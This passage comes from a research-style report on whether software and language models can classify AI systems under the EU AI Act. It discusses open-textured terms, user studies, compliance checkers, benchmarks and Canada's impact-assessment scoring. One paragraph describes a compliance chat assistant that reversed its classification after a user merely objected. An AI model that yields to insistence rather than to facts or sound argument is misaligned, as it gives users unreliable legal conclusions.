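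For "narrow procedural task", the dimensions might include how much of the original material a human still sees and how directly the tool's output feeds into the decision. American courts had set many precedents on trade secrets, but there are none yet on Article 6. The Commission's examples are the nearest substitute, but most describe an invented system in a sentence or two, and no opposing party has challenged them. A person would also have to decide where every new product falls on each dimension, and "how directly" is open to argument.

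### Leaving the answer undetermined

A program doesn't have to answer every question. Anne Gardner's 1987 program on contract formation tried to separate easy questions from hard ones, which it left to a human. Developers can represent unanswered questions by adding a third value, "unknown", to true and false, and using rules set out by the mathematician Stephen Kleene. Under these rules, "A or B" is true if either part is true, even if the other is unknown.

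Suppose a system has an Annex III use. It is high-risk if it profiles people or if it meets none of the exemption conditions, so Kleene's rules give these results:

| Does it profile people? | Does it meet a condition? | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Unknown | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unknown | Yes | Unknown |

An open term therefore prevents classification only when the result depends on it. The ranking tool profiles people, so the term doesn't affect its classification. But if a program can't determine whether the reformatting tool's task is narrow, and no other condition applies, it can't classify the tool.

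To use "unknown" sensibly, the programmer has to know which terms are open. Clement Guitton, Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues investigated whether people can agree on this in *The Challenge of Open-Texture in Law* (2024). They asked 26 participants to mark the open-textured words in legal texts and compared the participants in pairs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

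```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)
```

The average kappa was about 0.7. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.7 means that they agree 85% of the time. Guitton and colleagues also found that four annotators were enough to flag the clauses that contain open terms, because 20 more gave similar results. Flagging the difficult parts of Article 6 should therefore need only a few annotators. However, the experiment did not test whether people agree on which tasks are "narrow", which is much harder than agreeing that the term is open.

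Guitton and colleagues also argue that how open a term is depends partly on the resources people bring to challenging its meaning. The licensing barrister's experience suggests that AI Act terms that look settled today may become contested later, so a programmer would have to repeat the flagging from time to time.

### Letting a language model judge

A language model can apply an open term to a product description without a definition or a list of exceptions. Judges have started to experiment with this. In 2024 the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", a question from an insurance dispute. He argued in a separate opinion that such models could help courts find the ordinary meaning of words because they are trained on so much ordinary writing.

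His argument is weaker for Article 6. Millions of people have written about landscaping, but legislators coined "narrow procedural task" as a condition for an exemption, and most writing about it comes from law firms, vendors and officials commenting on the Act. A model that applies the phrase may be repeating the most common commentary. Unlike any method based on explicit rules, the model can react to a feature nobody thought to list, such as a document converter that silently drops pages. But it can also call a toy car a vehicle in the same confident tone it uses for a family car. A developer can allow "unclear" as a third answer, but would then have to check whether the model gives that answer in the right cases.

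### "Safety component"

"Safety component" is partly ambiguous because EU laws define it differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component must serve a safety function, its failure must endanger people, and the manufacturer must sell it separately. The Lifts Directive uses a fixed list of devices. The AI Act requires only that the component serve a safety function or that its failure be dangerous. The European Commission treats the AI Act's definition as independent of the others, so a company can't reuse its classification under the Machinery Regulation.

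The meaning of "safety component" varies even within the AI Act. For critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, a recital excludes components used only for cybersecurity. Under the Annex I route, the Commission says that a cybersecurity component can qualify if its failure could endanger people or property. Software handles such differences easily if the programmer gives each meaning its own name.

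The word "endangers" is harder. In the draft guidelines, the European Commission requires more than a theoretical possibility of danger and excludes purely financial loss and inconvenience. Lifts illustrate the test. Simon and colleagues describe three AI systems based on the draft:

- one that shuts the lift down when its cable is too worn, which has a safety function
- one that controls how fast the doors close, which could injure someone if it malfunctions
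- one that chooses the order in which the lift stops at different floors, which is not a safety component

Even examples that look this clear can become uncertain. Suppose the system that chooses a lift's floors keeps running during a fire and sends people to the burning floor. Its purpose and software haven't changed, but whether its failure endangers anyone now depends on how the building handles alarms. An engineer could settle this by examining the lift, but a program that had stored "chooses floors: not a safety component" would apply that entry without checking the alarms.

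The Commission's household examples have similar limits. Most smart home devices fall outside the definition of a safety component, but the Commission cautions in a footnote that thermostats, door locks and child locks may qualify, particularly where there are children or vulnerable users. A toy that recommends music also falls outside it. But the Commission counts serious psychological trauma as harm to health, and it gives no example of a toy that holds conversations with a child.

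For this term, the best approach is probably to ask engineers about specific failures and their effects. The Commission names system architecture and failure analysis as key evidence. A lawyer would still have to decide how likely or serious the harm needs to be, but would be deciding about a known failure.

### "Narrow procedural task"

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a task is no longer a narrow procedural task if it involves a "value judgement" about data that matters to the decision. Sorting school applications by the grade each applicant has applied for still counts as a narrow procedural task.

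The distinction between filing documents and judging them works well for obvious products but less well for those in between. The Commission's visa example includes a folder called "supporting evidence". If a system puts an employer's letter there and a friend's letter under "other", an official may take the employer's letter more seriously, so it is unclear whether the system has only filed the letters or has judged them. The example also covers exact duplicates but not near-duplicates, such as two versions of a bank statement with different balances. Marking the second version as a duplicate could hide the most important document in the file.

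Search tools are particularly hard to classify. Nearly all modern ones rank their results, and the Commission regards ranking input data as more than a narrow procedural task. A tool that searches case files might therefore fail that exemption condition. But a recital to the Act lists searching as a preparatory task, which can qualify under a different condition. The tool might then still be exempt, unless the Commission thinks the order of the results influences the decision.

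The Commission also thinks that a system can qualify for the exemption if it detects incomplete forms so that staff can return them to the applicant. Suppose a welfare office uses such a system and cancels any claim that isn't complete within ten days. A wrong flag could cause someone to lose their benefits, even though the system only looks for empty boxes. This is Fuller's objection applied to the AI Act. The system seems to fit the wording of the Commission's example but not the purpose of the exemption, which is to release systems that don't materially affect decisions.

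Rules that can conflict suit this term better than a single definition. A program could exempt a tool when all the considerations favor exemption and otherwise show the arguments to a lawyer. A precise definition could also work if it were strict, for example if it accepted only tools that keep every document visible, in its original order and without labels, but some providers who deserve the exemption would have to ask a lawyer.

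### "Limited capacity"

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's definition of an AI system exclude some systems that infer only narrowly, because of their "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". Examples include chess programs that rely on classical search and hand-written evaluation rules, and simple forecasts based on an average.

The phrase describes a scale but sets no point at which a system stops being limited. For example, many lenders score credit applicants with logistic regression, a statistical method that learns from past loans how much weight to give to income, debts and other facts. The 2025 guidelines mention logistic regression among the established optimisation methods that can fall outside the definition. They also name supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, as a typical AI technique, and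 fitting a logistic regression to past loans is supervised learning. Evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals is an Annex III use, so the same scoring tool could be high-risk or entirely outside the Act, depending on how one reads a phrase in non-binding guidelines.

The Commission adds that long-established use can indicate that a system does no more than basic data processing. This makes the boundary depend on the date, since neural networks have also been in use for decades. A programmer could set a sharp limit, for example by treating every model with learned parameters as AI. That rule would be easy to check and would err on the side of more duties, but it would contradict at least some of the Commission's examples. Because the guidance gives a questionnaire or a language model little basis for classifying a borderline system, the most sensible output is "undetermined, treat as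 AI unless a lawyer disagrees".

### Whether more examples would help

The European Commission describes its examples as non-exhaustive and may update them. They are non-binding but could still carry considerable weight. Simon and colleagues expect them to influence how national authorities interpret the Act, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) makes the same prediction. Even a long list of examples would not necessarily remove the need for judgement.

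Each new example settles how to classify similar products but usually creates a new boundary. The European Commission attached several conditions to the visa example alone, and each can lead to a new dispute. According to Simon and colleagues, the draft's financial services examples count mortgages as an essential service but not premium credit cards, which leaves the status of ordinary credit cards and car loans open to dispute.

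The examples are still useful because companies tend to build similar products. A few hundred good examples might be enough to classify most products on sale, even though infinitely many imaginable products would remain unclear. The unsettled cases would increasingly be new kinds of product and products deliberately designed to sit near a boundary. More examples should therefore make a classifier more reliable on ordinary products but not on unusual ones. Reporting a single accuracy figure for both would hide this difference.

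### The argument against automation

Open texture seems to support a simple argument that software can't classify AI systems reliably:

1. Article 6 contains open-textured terms.
2. Nobody can write rules in advance that settle every case under an open-textured term.
3. A program consists of rules written in advance.
4. A reliable classifier has to settle every case.
5. Therefore no program can be a reliable classifier.

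Article 6 contains open-textured terms, so more or less by definition, no rules can settle every possible case in advance. But a compliance tool only has to deal with the products that companies actually make, and many products can be classified without deciding exactly where the boundaries of those terms lie.

Prolog and Catala programs are rules written in advance, but that description fits language models less well. Nobody wrote down how they should treat a visa folder, and they will produce an answer even for products that didn't exist when developers trained them. Where the law leaves a choice open, that ability alone doesn't justify automating the decision, because it doesn't give the model the authority to choose.

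The weakest step in the argument is the demand that a reliable classifier settle every case, which no lawyer could do. A more reasonable standard is that it should be right about clear cases and recognise the unclear ones. Routen and Bench-Capon knew of nobody who believed that deduction from encoded rules was a complete model of legal reasoning. They thought the program should work out the logical consequences and the user should decide what to do with them.

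Fuller's truck makes even this standard difficult to meet. A program built on it would look for conflicting rules or missing answers and pass those cases to a human. The truck produces neither, since it is plainly a vehicle and the park plainly bans vehicles. The system that flags incomplete welfare forms could likewise get through a classifier without being sent to a human. Such cases support a narrower argument against automation, that software will sometimes give a clear but wrong answer with no sign that anything unusual has happened. This argument is much harder to answer than the original. Developers can reduce the problem by asking what happens to people when the system makes a mistake, even where the rule doesn't require the question, and by having a person review a random sample of the apparently clear results.

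### Comparing software with people

People who classify AI systems face the same open terms, so a program's mistakes mean little until they are compared with those of the lawyer or compliance officer who would otherwise do the job. Both the program and the person can only predict what an authority or court would decide. Comparing software with the Court of Justice would be unfair because the Court's answer becomes the law.

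A good lawyer still has some advantages. They can notice that a product is odd in a way the questionnaire didn't anticipate, ask to see it working, and change their mind about which question matters. A provider who is in doubt can also ask the European Commission's AI Act service desk or a market surveillance authority. A program can recommend this, but its developer has to decide when it should.

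Human judgement can also be inconsistent. Two lawyers may reach different conclusions about the same tool, and a tired lawyer may classify two identical tools differently. Many small companies wouldn't hire a lawyer, so their realistic alternative to a program is an employee with a search engine. For them, a program that classifies the clear cases correctly and refers the rest to a person could be an improvement, even if it is worse than a specialist.

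A fair test would give specialists, ordinary employees and a program the same product descriptions and let all of them answer "unclear". Any new examples in the Commission's final guidelines would make good test cases, provided nobody had seen them before. The testers should count confident wrong answers separately from "unclear" answers, because a provider who gets an "unclear" answer can act on it.

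A program's mistakes can affect more people than a lawyer's, even if both make mistakes equally often. If a lawyer wrongly decides that ranked search results are harmless, that affects their own clients, and another lawyer may disagree. If the developer of a popular compliance checker makes the same mistake, thousands of companies may receive the wrong answer in one week. Once someone notices the mistake, the developer can correct it for all future users with a single edit.

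## How accurately do existing tools and language models classify AI systems?

In published tests, people and language models chose the category that researchers considered correct for between 66% and 90% of AI systems. The figures are hard to compare because each study used its own cases and the earliest studies used drafts of the AI Act. They also don't measure how often a market surveillance authority would agree with the classifications, since the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The studies are more informative about which systems are hard to classify and what mistakes people and tools make.

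### How often experts can't decide

In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German initiative appliedAI classified 106 AI systems from a public library of examples, roughly ten for each of ten business functions. A working group with partner companies had turned the drafts of the Act into four questions: whether something is an AI system, whether the Act covers it, whether it is prohibited, and whether it is high-risk. The initiative classified 19 systems as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. It could not classify the other 42 (40%).

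The difficulty varied a lot between business functions. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing and sales systems were low-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. Some doubts were about law enforcement. For example, the law requires banks to look for money laundering, and it was unclear whether a bank's software for this works "on behalf of" the authorities. Others were about safety components. Predictive maintenance software, which warns that a machine is about to fail, often isn't part of the machine, and it was unclear from the drafts whether such software could still count as a component. More information about the products would not have resolved these doubts.

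Between 18% and 58% of the systems would have been high-risk, depending on how the unclear cases were resolved. The European Commission had estimated 5% to 15% for all AI applications. The 40% share of unclear cases probably overstates the difficulty today, because the descriptions were short illustrations and legislators later changed the AI Act's text. But in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) also often could not tell whether a provision applied when they classified German AI products under the Commission's original draft with experts in computer science and law.

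The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) assessed 628 German AI startups under the final Act. Its reviewers could not classify 69 of them (11%). In many of these cases, they lacked a fact that the company would know. For instance, one startup tracks people's movements in ordinary video, but its website didn't make clear whether the software can also identify them.

The newer study had an easier task, which may explain some of the drop from 40% to 11%. Its reviewers started from a category that language models had already suggested. They also ignored the Article 6(3) exemption because there was no official guidance on it yet. The exemption's four conditions are four of the ten legal judgements in the high-risk test, so the reviewers skipped some of the hardest questions. Some of the startups they counted as high-risk may be exempt.

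### Does a decision tree help?

In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) tested whether a decision tree, a series of questions leading to a category, helps people classify AI systems. They recruited 16 people working in AI-related fields, seven with a legal background and nine without. Each participant classified four short descriptions using only the relevant parts of the draft Act, and then four others using the decision tree. They rotated the descriptions so that each appeared equally often with and without the tree.

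Four of the eight descriptions were "obvious" cases that the draft Act itself dealt with, such as a spam filter. The others were borderline systems from the research literature. Hanif and colleagues calculated accuracy only for the obvious cases, where they could take the right answer from the draft:

| Participants | Correct without the tree | Correct with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Legal background | 71.4% | 78.6% |
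| No legal background | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| All | 65.6% | 71.9% |

Participants gave 32 answers about obvious cases with the tree and 32 without it. They got two more right with the tree, one in each group, which is too small a difference to show that the tree works. Even with the tree, they misclassified more than a quarter of the cases that were supposed to be obvious.

The researchers also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. With the tree, alpha rose from 0.32 to 0.44 for the obvious cases but fell from 0.23 to 0.09 for the borderline ones. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

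The tree's first question may have caused some of the errors. *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework* (Hanif, 2023), the master's thesis behind the study, lists all 20 questions. The first asks whether the system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights or EU values. Anyone who answers "no" skips the questions about high-risk uses and goes straight to those about transparency. One of the obvious cases was a system that recognises patients' emotions, which the researchers counted as high-risk. Nearly half of the participants thought it would help patients without seriously breaching their rights, so they ended up at "limited risk".

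The Act doesn't require providers to make that judgement first, and a tree that started with the Annex III uses would have included a direct question about emotion recognition. Hanif also left the exemptions out of the questions and showed them only after the result, because people who tried earlier versions of the tree found those versions too long. A questionnaire that people are willing to finish may therefore be too short to represent the law.

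All 16 participants said the tree was helpful, but people's opinion of a tool is a poor guide to whether it gives them the right answer. The tree saved time for participants who didn't know the draft Act and slowed down those who did.

### Practitioners with their own systems

Schnitzer and colleagues built a web tool based on the final Act, and 78 employees of one very large company used it to classify AI systems from their own work. The researchers watched 11 of them over a shared screen. The other 67 worked alone while the software recorded what they clicked.

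Of those 67 people, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine said they had struggled to tell whether another EU product law covers their system and requires an outside assessment. This question is central to the Annex I route. Answering it requires knowing where to look, because Annex I refers to about 20 laws, each with its own scope and procedures, even though the route looks easy to automate because it depends mostly on lookups. Most of the observed participants had a background in data science or engineering. A product safety specialist might have found the question routine, so a company can improve its results by assigning each part of the questionnaire to someone with the relevant expertise.

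In the observed sessions, several participants also made a mistake without noticing it. When the tool listed the prohibited practices, they thought about how someone could misuse their system instead of what they intended it for, and this often led them to the wrong category. Others couldn't say clearly what their product was for because it was unfinished or had many functions.

Schnitzer and colleagues measured difficulty and confidence, not accuracy. They did not determine the correct category for each of the 67 systems, so the 46 people who reported no difficulty may still have been wrong. The button for contacting an expert could only help people who realised they needed it, and only six of the 67 participants clicked it, although participants rated the availability of an expert very highly.

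### Twelve compliance checkers

In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 compliance checkers online and studied 12 that were popular and open to the public. Eight are questionnaires and two are chat assistants. The other two analyse technical material, such as a model's documentation or test results, and don't assign a risk category. The sample includes the European Commission's checker and the one from artificialintelligenceact.eu, which had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

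The researchers wrote six scenarios:

- an employer that uses emotion recognition on its staff
- a provider of software for screening CVs
- an online shop with a customer service chatbot
- a provider of a general-purpose AI model
- a company that uses a spam filter
- a developer of a model used only for research

Tao and colleagues answered all eight questionnaires for every scenario and collected the 48 reports. Most of the scenarios are textbook examples of their category, so they test whether a tool handles ordinary cases. The study examined what the tools cover and how they present their results. It gives no accuracy rate because the researchers did not want to claim a definitive legal answer for every output.

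Ten of the 12 tools cover the prohibited practices in Article 5 and the high-risk test in Article 6, but only four or five cover each of the main requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Three mention registration in the EU database. A provider that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption has to register its system, so it may break the law if it follows a tool that reports only "not high-risk".

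The eight questionnaires also differ in how well they explain their results. Four don't tell users whether they are a provider or a deployer, and three give no legal justification for the category. None of the 12 tools checks whether the user's answers are complete or consistent.

Tao and colleagues found some outright errors. The TÜV Risk Navigator, from a German testing company, asked whether a system performs "real-time biometric identification" and classified it as prohibited if the user said yes. The ban covers only law enforcement in public places. That rule is simple to encode, but the question omitted both conditions, so a private company with such a system had to give a false answer to continue. Another checker, from the company TRAIL ML, avoided the problem by including both conditions in its question.

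### Reports full of "may" and "likely"

To measure how definite the reports were, Tao and colleagues counted sentences that contained at least one of 213 hedging expressions, such as "may" or "likely". On average, 65% of a report's sentences contained one, with 34% for the TÜV tool and 83% for the Commission's. Earlier studies found hedging in about 13% to 23% of sentences in collections of mostly scientific text.

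A legal tool's report should hedge when the law is unclear or a fact is missing, so a high figure isn't necessarily a fault. But the reports on the spam filter, one of the easiest systems to classify, averaged 73%, compared with 49% for the CV-screening software. This suggests that the tools hedge out of general caution, whether or not the case is doubtful. However, some of the reports are very short, and a single "may" can raise the figure for a three-sentence report to 33%.

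In one report, the checker from artificialintelligenceact.eu warned that high-risk obligations "may apply directly or indirectly" without explaining how to find out, which leaves users with little to act on. Tao and colleagues suggest that a tool should give its current conclusion, name the missing fact, and explain how that fact would change the result. This would be fairly easy with explicit rules that allow "unknown" as a third value alongside true and false.

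### Chat assistants that change their answer

One of the two chat assistants, EU AI Act Insight, is a customised version of ChatGPT. Tao and colleagues gave it the same prompt using two OpenAI models. It classified the system as prohibited with GPT-4o but as high-risk with GPT-5, which the researchers considered correct. A customer who followed GPT-4o's answer might have abandoned a lawful product.

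In another conversation, an assistant first classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The second answer was better, but the user could not tell whether the assistant had recognised a legal mistake or simply deferred to the objection. Objecting to a correct answer might have led it to give a wrong one.

These are single examples, so they don't show how often such reversals happen. A developer could measure that by repeating each conversation many times with correct and incorrect objections. A good assistant would change its answer when the user gives a new fact or a sound argument, but not when the user merely insists.

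### How researchers score a classifier

A single accuracy figure can hide important differences between kinds of mistakes. Suppose a tool examines 100 AI systems, of which 20 are high-risk. It labels 25 as high-risk, but only 15 of those labels are right, so it wrongly labels 10 systems as high-risk and misses 5 that are.

```
precision = correct high-risk labels ÷ all high-risk labels    = 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60
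recall    = correct high-risk labels ÷ all high-risk systems   = 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75
F1        = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)      = 0.67
```

The tool also classified 70 other systems correctly, so its accuracy is 85%. A tool that labeled every system "not high-risk" would have 80% accuracy but zero recall.

Low precision is expensive for companies, which may pay to meet high-risk requirements that don't apply to their systems. Research for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, cited by the appliedAI Institute, estimated that a business with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one high-risk product. Low recall mainly harms other people, such as job applicants who may be ranked by an unrecognised high-risk system without the required human oversight. F1 gives both kinds of error equal weight, but legislators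 and companies have no particular reason to do the same.

### A language model tested on invented systems

The benchmark that Davvetas and colleagues created consists of 339 invented AI systems. They asked one language model, gpt-oss-120b, to write descriptions that fit a given category. They then gave the descriptions to a smaller model, mistral-small3.2, together with relevant articles of the Act that a search program had retrieved, and asked it for the category. The results were:

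| | Prohibited | High-risk | Limited-risk | Minimal-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Recall | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| F1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The smaller model classified about 71% of the systems correctly. It did well on the two most serious categories but correctly classified only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk systems. It assigned most of the others to limited risk, which is why precision is so low for the limited-risk category.

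The test itself probably caused much of this confusion. "Limited risk" comes from the popular pyramid, not the Act, and the prompt for the smaller model only named the four categories, so the model had to guess what "limited" meant. The prompt also asked it to consider privacy, potential misuse and the balance between security and individual rights. A model that weighs dangers in general instead of checking the Act's descriptions will tend to find some risk in almost anything, including a spam filter that reads private email.

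The high scores for the serious categories should also count for less, because the descriptions often make the answer obvious. One prohibited system is a "subconscious influence engine" that nudges shoppers "without their conscious awareness". No company would describe its own product this way. The first model was also told to make every prohibited system a clear violation and to avoid the exceptions, so the smaller model rarely had to deal with the difficult part of Article 5.

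Even so, the first model produced some doubtful cases. In one, a system manipulates social media content to influence how people vote. Davvetas and colleagues acknowledge that it could be high-risk or prohibited, but the benchmark accepts only one answer. The same problem affects any system that is high-risk and has transparency duties.

### Five language models and 628 startups

The appliedAI Institute tested language models on startups' products. A version of GPT-4o searched each startup's website and wrote descriptions of its products, 2,451 in total. Five models, all from 2024 or early 2025, then classified every product, and the study used the most common answer, or the lower category if there was a tie. Two people checked the results and corrected the ones they thought were wrong. For each startup, the study reports only the riskiest product.

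Leaving out the 69 startups that the reviewers couldn't classify, the models' category matched the final one for 501 of 559, or 89.6%:

| Final category | Models said high-risk | Models said transparency duties | Models said low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 |

For high-risk startups, recall was 100% and precision was 72%, so the models tended to overstate risk, even though ties went to the lower category. Reporting only each startup's riskiest product may explain some of this. If the models flagged 5% of harmless products, a startup with four such products would have about a 19% chance of having at least one flagged.

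Precision would also be lower in a population with a smaller share of high-risk systems. In this study, the models wrongly flagged 55 of the 417 startups that were not high-risk, or 13%. If 100 of 1,000 systems were high-risk, which is in the middle of the Commission's original estimate, models with the same error rates would flag all 100 and about 119 others. Most of their warnings would then be false alarms. A company that tests a classifier on a balanced set of examples can easily overlook this drop in precision.

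The reviewers saw the models' answers and explanations before deciding, which may have inflated the 100% recall. They changed the category of 58 startups and lowered it in 57 of those cases. The models may have missed almost nothing, but it is also easier to notice an unjustified "high-risk" label than to spot a risk that five models have overlooked, especially when the only source is a short summary of a website. The institute could test this by having other reviewers classify a sample without seeing the models' answers.

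### What stronger models might change

All the models in these tests are old by the standards of December 2026. Current models are much better at following complicated instructions and reading long documents. They would probably avoid mistakes such as treating every use of real-time biometric identification as prohibited. A developer could also give them the draft guidelines and all of a provider's sales material, whereas the earlier tests used a few lines of description.

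But a better model can't supply a fact that isn't in the documents, such as whether the motion-tracking software can identify people, or settle a legal question that the Act leaves open. It could recognise both situations and ask for the missing fact or refer the question to a lawyer. A useful new test would check whether it does. Davvetas and colleagues gave the model no credit for answering "unclear", either in their four categories or in their scoring.

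Tests of legal ability don't necessarily cover classification either. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which language models read excerpts from technical documentation and judge whether an AI system complies with the Act. It covers five of the requirements for high-risk systems, including data governance and human oversight. Every system in the test is presumed to be high-risk, so the benchmark measures the step after classification. A model could be excellent at finding gaps in a risk management plan and still misjudge whether the company needed one.

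### Nobody has the official answers

For most AI systems under the Act, no authority or court has provided the correct answers (the "ground truth") to test against. Each study therefore used a substitute, and each substitute affects the score differently.

Hanif and colleagues took their reference answers from examples in the draft Act, which are fairly reliable but cover only easy cases. Davvetas and colleagues told a language model to invent high-risk systems, and their benchmark labels whatever it produced as high-risk. The smaller model's score therefore measures how well it can infer those instructions, and the score goes up if both models misunderstand the law in the same way. The appliedAI Institute had reviewers correct the models' work, and it acknowledges that the reviewers may also have made mistakes.

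Errors in the ground truth limit what a test can reveal. Imagine that a tool is right 95% of the time about whether a system is high-risk, but the test's own answers are wrong 10% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the tool will match the test's answers in only 86% of cases:

```
0.95 × 0.90  +  0.05 × 0.10  =  0.86
```

A worse tool could score higher than a better one if it made the same mistakes as the test's answer key. When experts disagree on a large share of cases, a difference of a few percentage points between two tools means very little.

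The answers can also become outdated. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) contains 641 classified AI systems and records who classified each batch and when. But the first 106 come from the 2023 study, so their categories are based on drafts that never became law. A developer who used the whole database without checking the dates would partly be testing a tool against the wrong rules.

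The best substitute at present is probably the set of examples in the Commission's draft guidelines, although the training data of any model trained after May 2026 may include both the examples and their answers. Testers can reduce this problem by writing new examples that each differ from an official one in one important detail, and having several lawyers classify them independently. If the lawyers disagree, testers should record the case as disputed.

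Official decisions on Annex III systems can start to accumulate after the rules begin to apply on 2 December 2027, but they won't be a representative sample. Authorities and courts mostly deal with systems that have drawn complaints or that a company and a regulator disagree about, and they will rarely have a reason to rule on ordinary products such as spam filters. A tool's accuracy on decided cases will therefore probably understate its accuracy on ordinary products.

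## What happens when a risk category is designed to be computed?

Canada's government calculates one legal risk category. When a federal department wants to automate decisions about people, it fills in an official questionnaire, and the score sets the risk level. A tester can therefore check a program's arithmetic without waiting for a court ruling. But someone still has to choose the answers, and a correctly computed score may be a poor measure of the danger.

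Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) explains the trade-off behind such schemes. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule because lawmakers decide beforehand what drivers may do, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what it means. A rule takes more effort to write, but lawmakers do that work once, whereas everyone who applies a standard has to work out what it requires. Rules therefore save effort overall when the same situation comes up often.

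Simple rules also sort some cases badly. The speed limit penalises a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty motorway, but allows 95 km/h in fog. Kaplow attributed such errors to the rules' simplicity, not to their being set in advance, since a rule with many conditions can match the actual danger more closely. But each extra condition makes the rule more expensive to write and apply.

### Canada's questionnaire

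Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make or support decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests, such as who may enter the country or receive a benefit. It took effect in April 2019, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before putting a system into production.

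The current scoring appears in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026. The risk questions produce a "raw impact score":

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** |

Another 41 questions cover consultation and safeguards, and give a mitigation score of up to 77. A department that reaches 80% of that maximum may deduct 15% from its raw score:

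```
if mitigation >= 0.80 × 77:
    score = 0.85 × raw
else:
    score = raw

percentage = 100 × score ÷ 169

Level I      0% to 25%     little to no impact
Level II    26% to 50%     moderate impact
Level III   51% to 75%     high impact
Level IV    76% to 100%    very high impact
```

The tool's code is public. The Government of Canada's *aia-eia-js* describes a prototype in which each answer's label contains its points, so `item1-3` adds three. Anyone who disagrees with a weight can find it and see how a different one would change the result.

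Even with this scheme, a programmer has to decide how to classify scores that fall between levels. A score of 43 points is 25.4%, which is above the top of Level I but below the bottom of Level II. Rounding to the nearest whole number puts it in Level I, while treating everything above 25% as Level II puts it in Level II. The published ranges don't settle this, so the result depends on how the official software handles the gap.

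### How one answer changes the level

Suppose a department has 84 raw points and 61 mitigation points, and then realises that its system makes assessments requiring judgement or discretion. In an older version of the questionnaire, answering "yes" to that question added four points. If the weight is the same today, the new answer moves the system up a level. One more mitigation point moves it back down:

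| Situation | Raw | Mitigation | Final score | Percentage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judgement required | 84 | 61 | 84 | 49.7% | II |
| Judgement required | 88 | 61 | 88 | 52.1% | III |
| Judgement required, one more safeguard point | 88 | 62 | 74.8 | 44.3% | II |

The difference matters to the people affected because a Level II system may decide cases without direct human involvement, while at Level III a person has to make the final decision.

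The deduction is all or nothing. In this example, the first 61 mitigation points take nothing off the score, and the 62nd takes off more than 13 points. The deduction also doesn't depend on whether the safeguards address the risks that produced the score. A department can, in effect, use points earned for protecting privacy to offset points for decisions that are hard to reverse.

The Secretariat also instructs departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This Canadian rule treats missing information as lower risk, so a department that never investigated a problem can score lower than one that investigated and found it. The programmers who encoded the British Nationality Act faced a similar choice when they had to decide how to treat missing facts about an abandoned baby.

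### What the points measure

A completed assessment shows how much interpretation can go into the answers. Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), which administers federal pay, assessed a prototype AI assistant for staff working through the backlog of pay problems connected with the Phoenix system. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, completed under an older version of the tool, gives a raw score of 54, which the deduction reduced to 46, placing the system at Level II.

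Three answers about technical connections (to several data sources, internet-connected devices and other IT systems) added 12 points. Five answers about likely effects on people's rights, dignity, health and finances, and on the environment, added six in total. The current version has different questions, but its data section can still add slightly more to the score than its impact section.

One of those six points came from a benefit. The department rated the effect on health and well-being "moderate" instead of "little to no impact" because the assistant would spare staff repetitive work and reduce their stress. This was a reasonable reading, since the question was about the size of the impact, but it raised a score that is supposed to measure risk. The department also wrote that the system would not automate any decisions, but then answered that it would make decisions or assessments requiring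 judgement. Both answers are defensible for a tool that advises staff, though another team might well have given a different second answer.

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticised the questionnaire for opening with "seemingly subjective" yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision are very high. That question no longer appears in the risk sections in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), and departments now have to explain more of their answers. But seven questions still require departments to choose between "little to no", "moderate", "high" and "very high" impact, terms with no sharper boundaries than "narrow procedural task" in the AI Act.

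Small changes of wording also matter. The 2025 text changed what the impacts "will likely be" to what they "may be". A team that follows the wording closely should now give more weight to serious but improbable harms, even if its system hasn't changed.

### How departments have used the questionnaire

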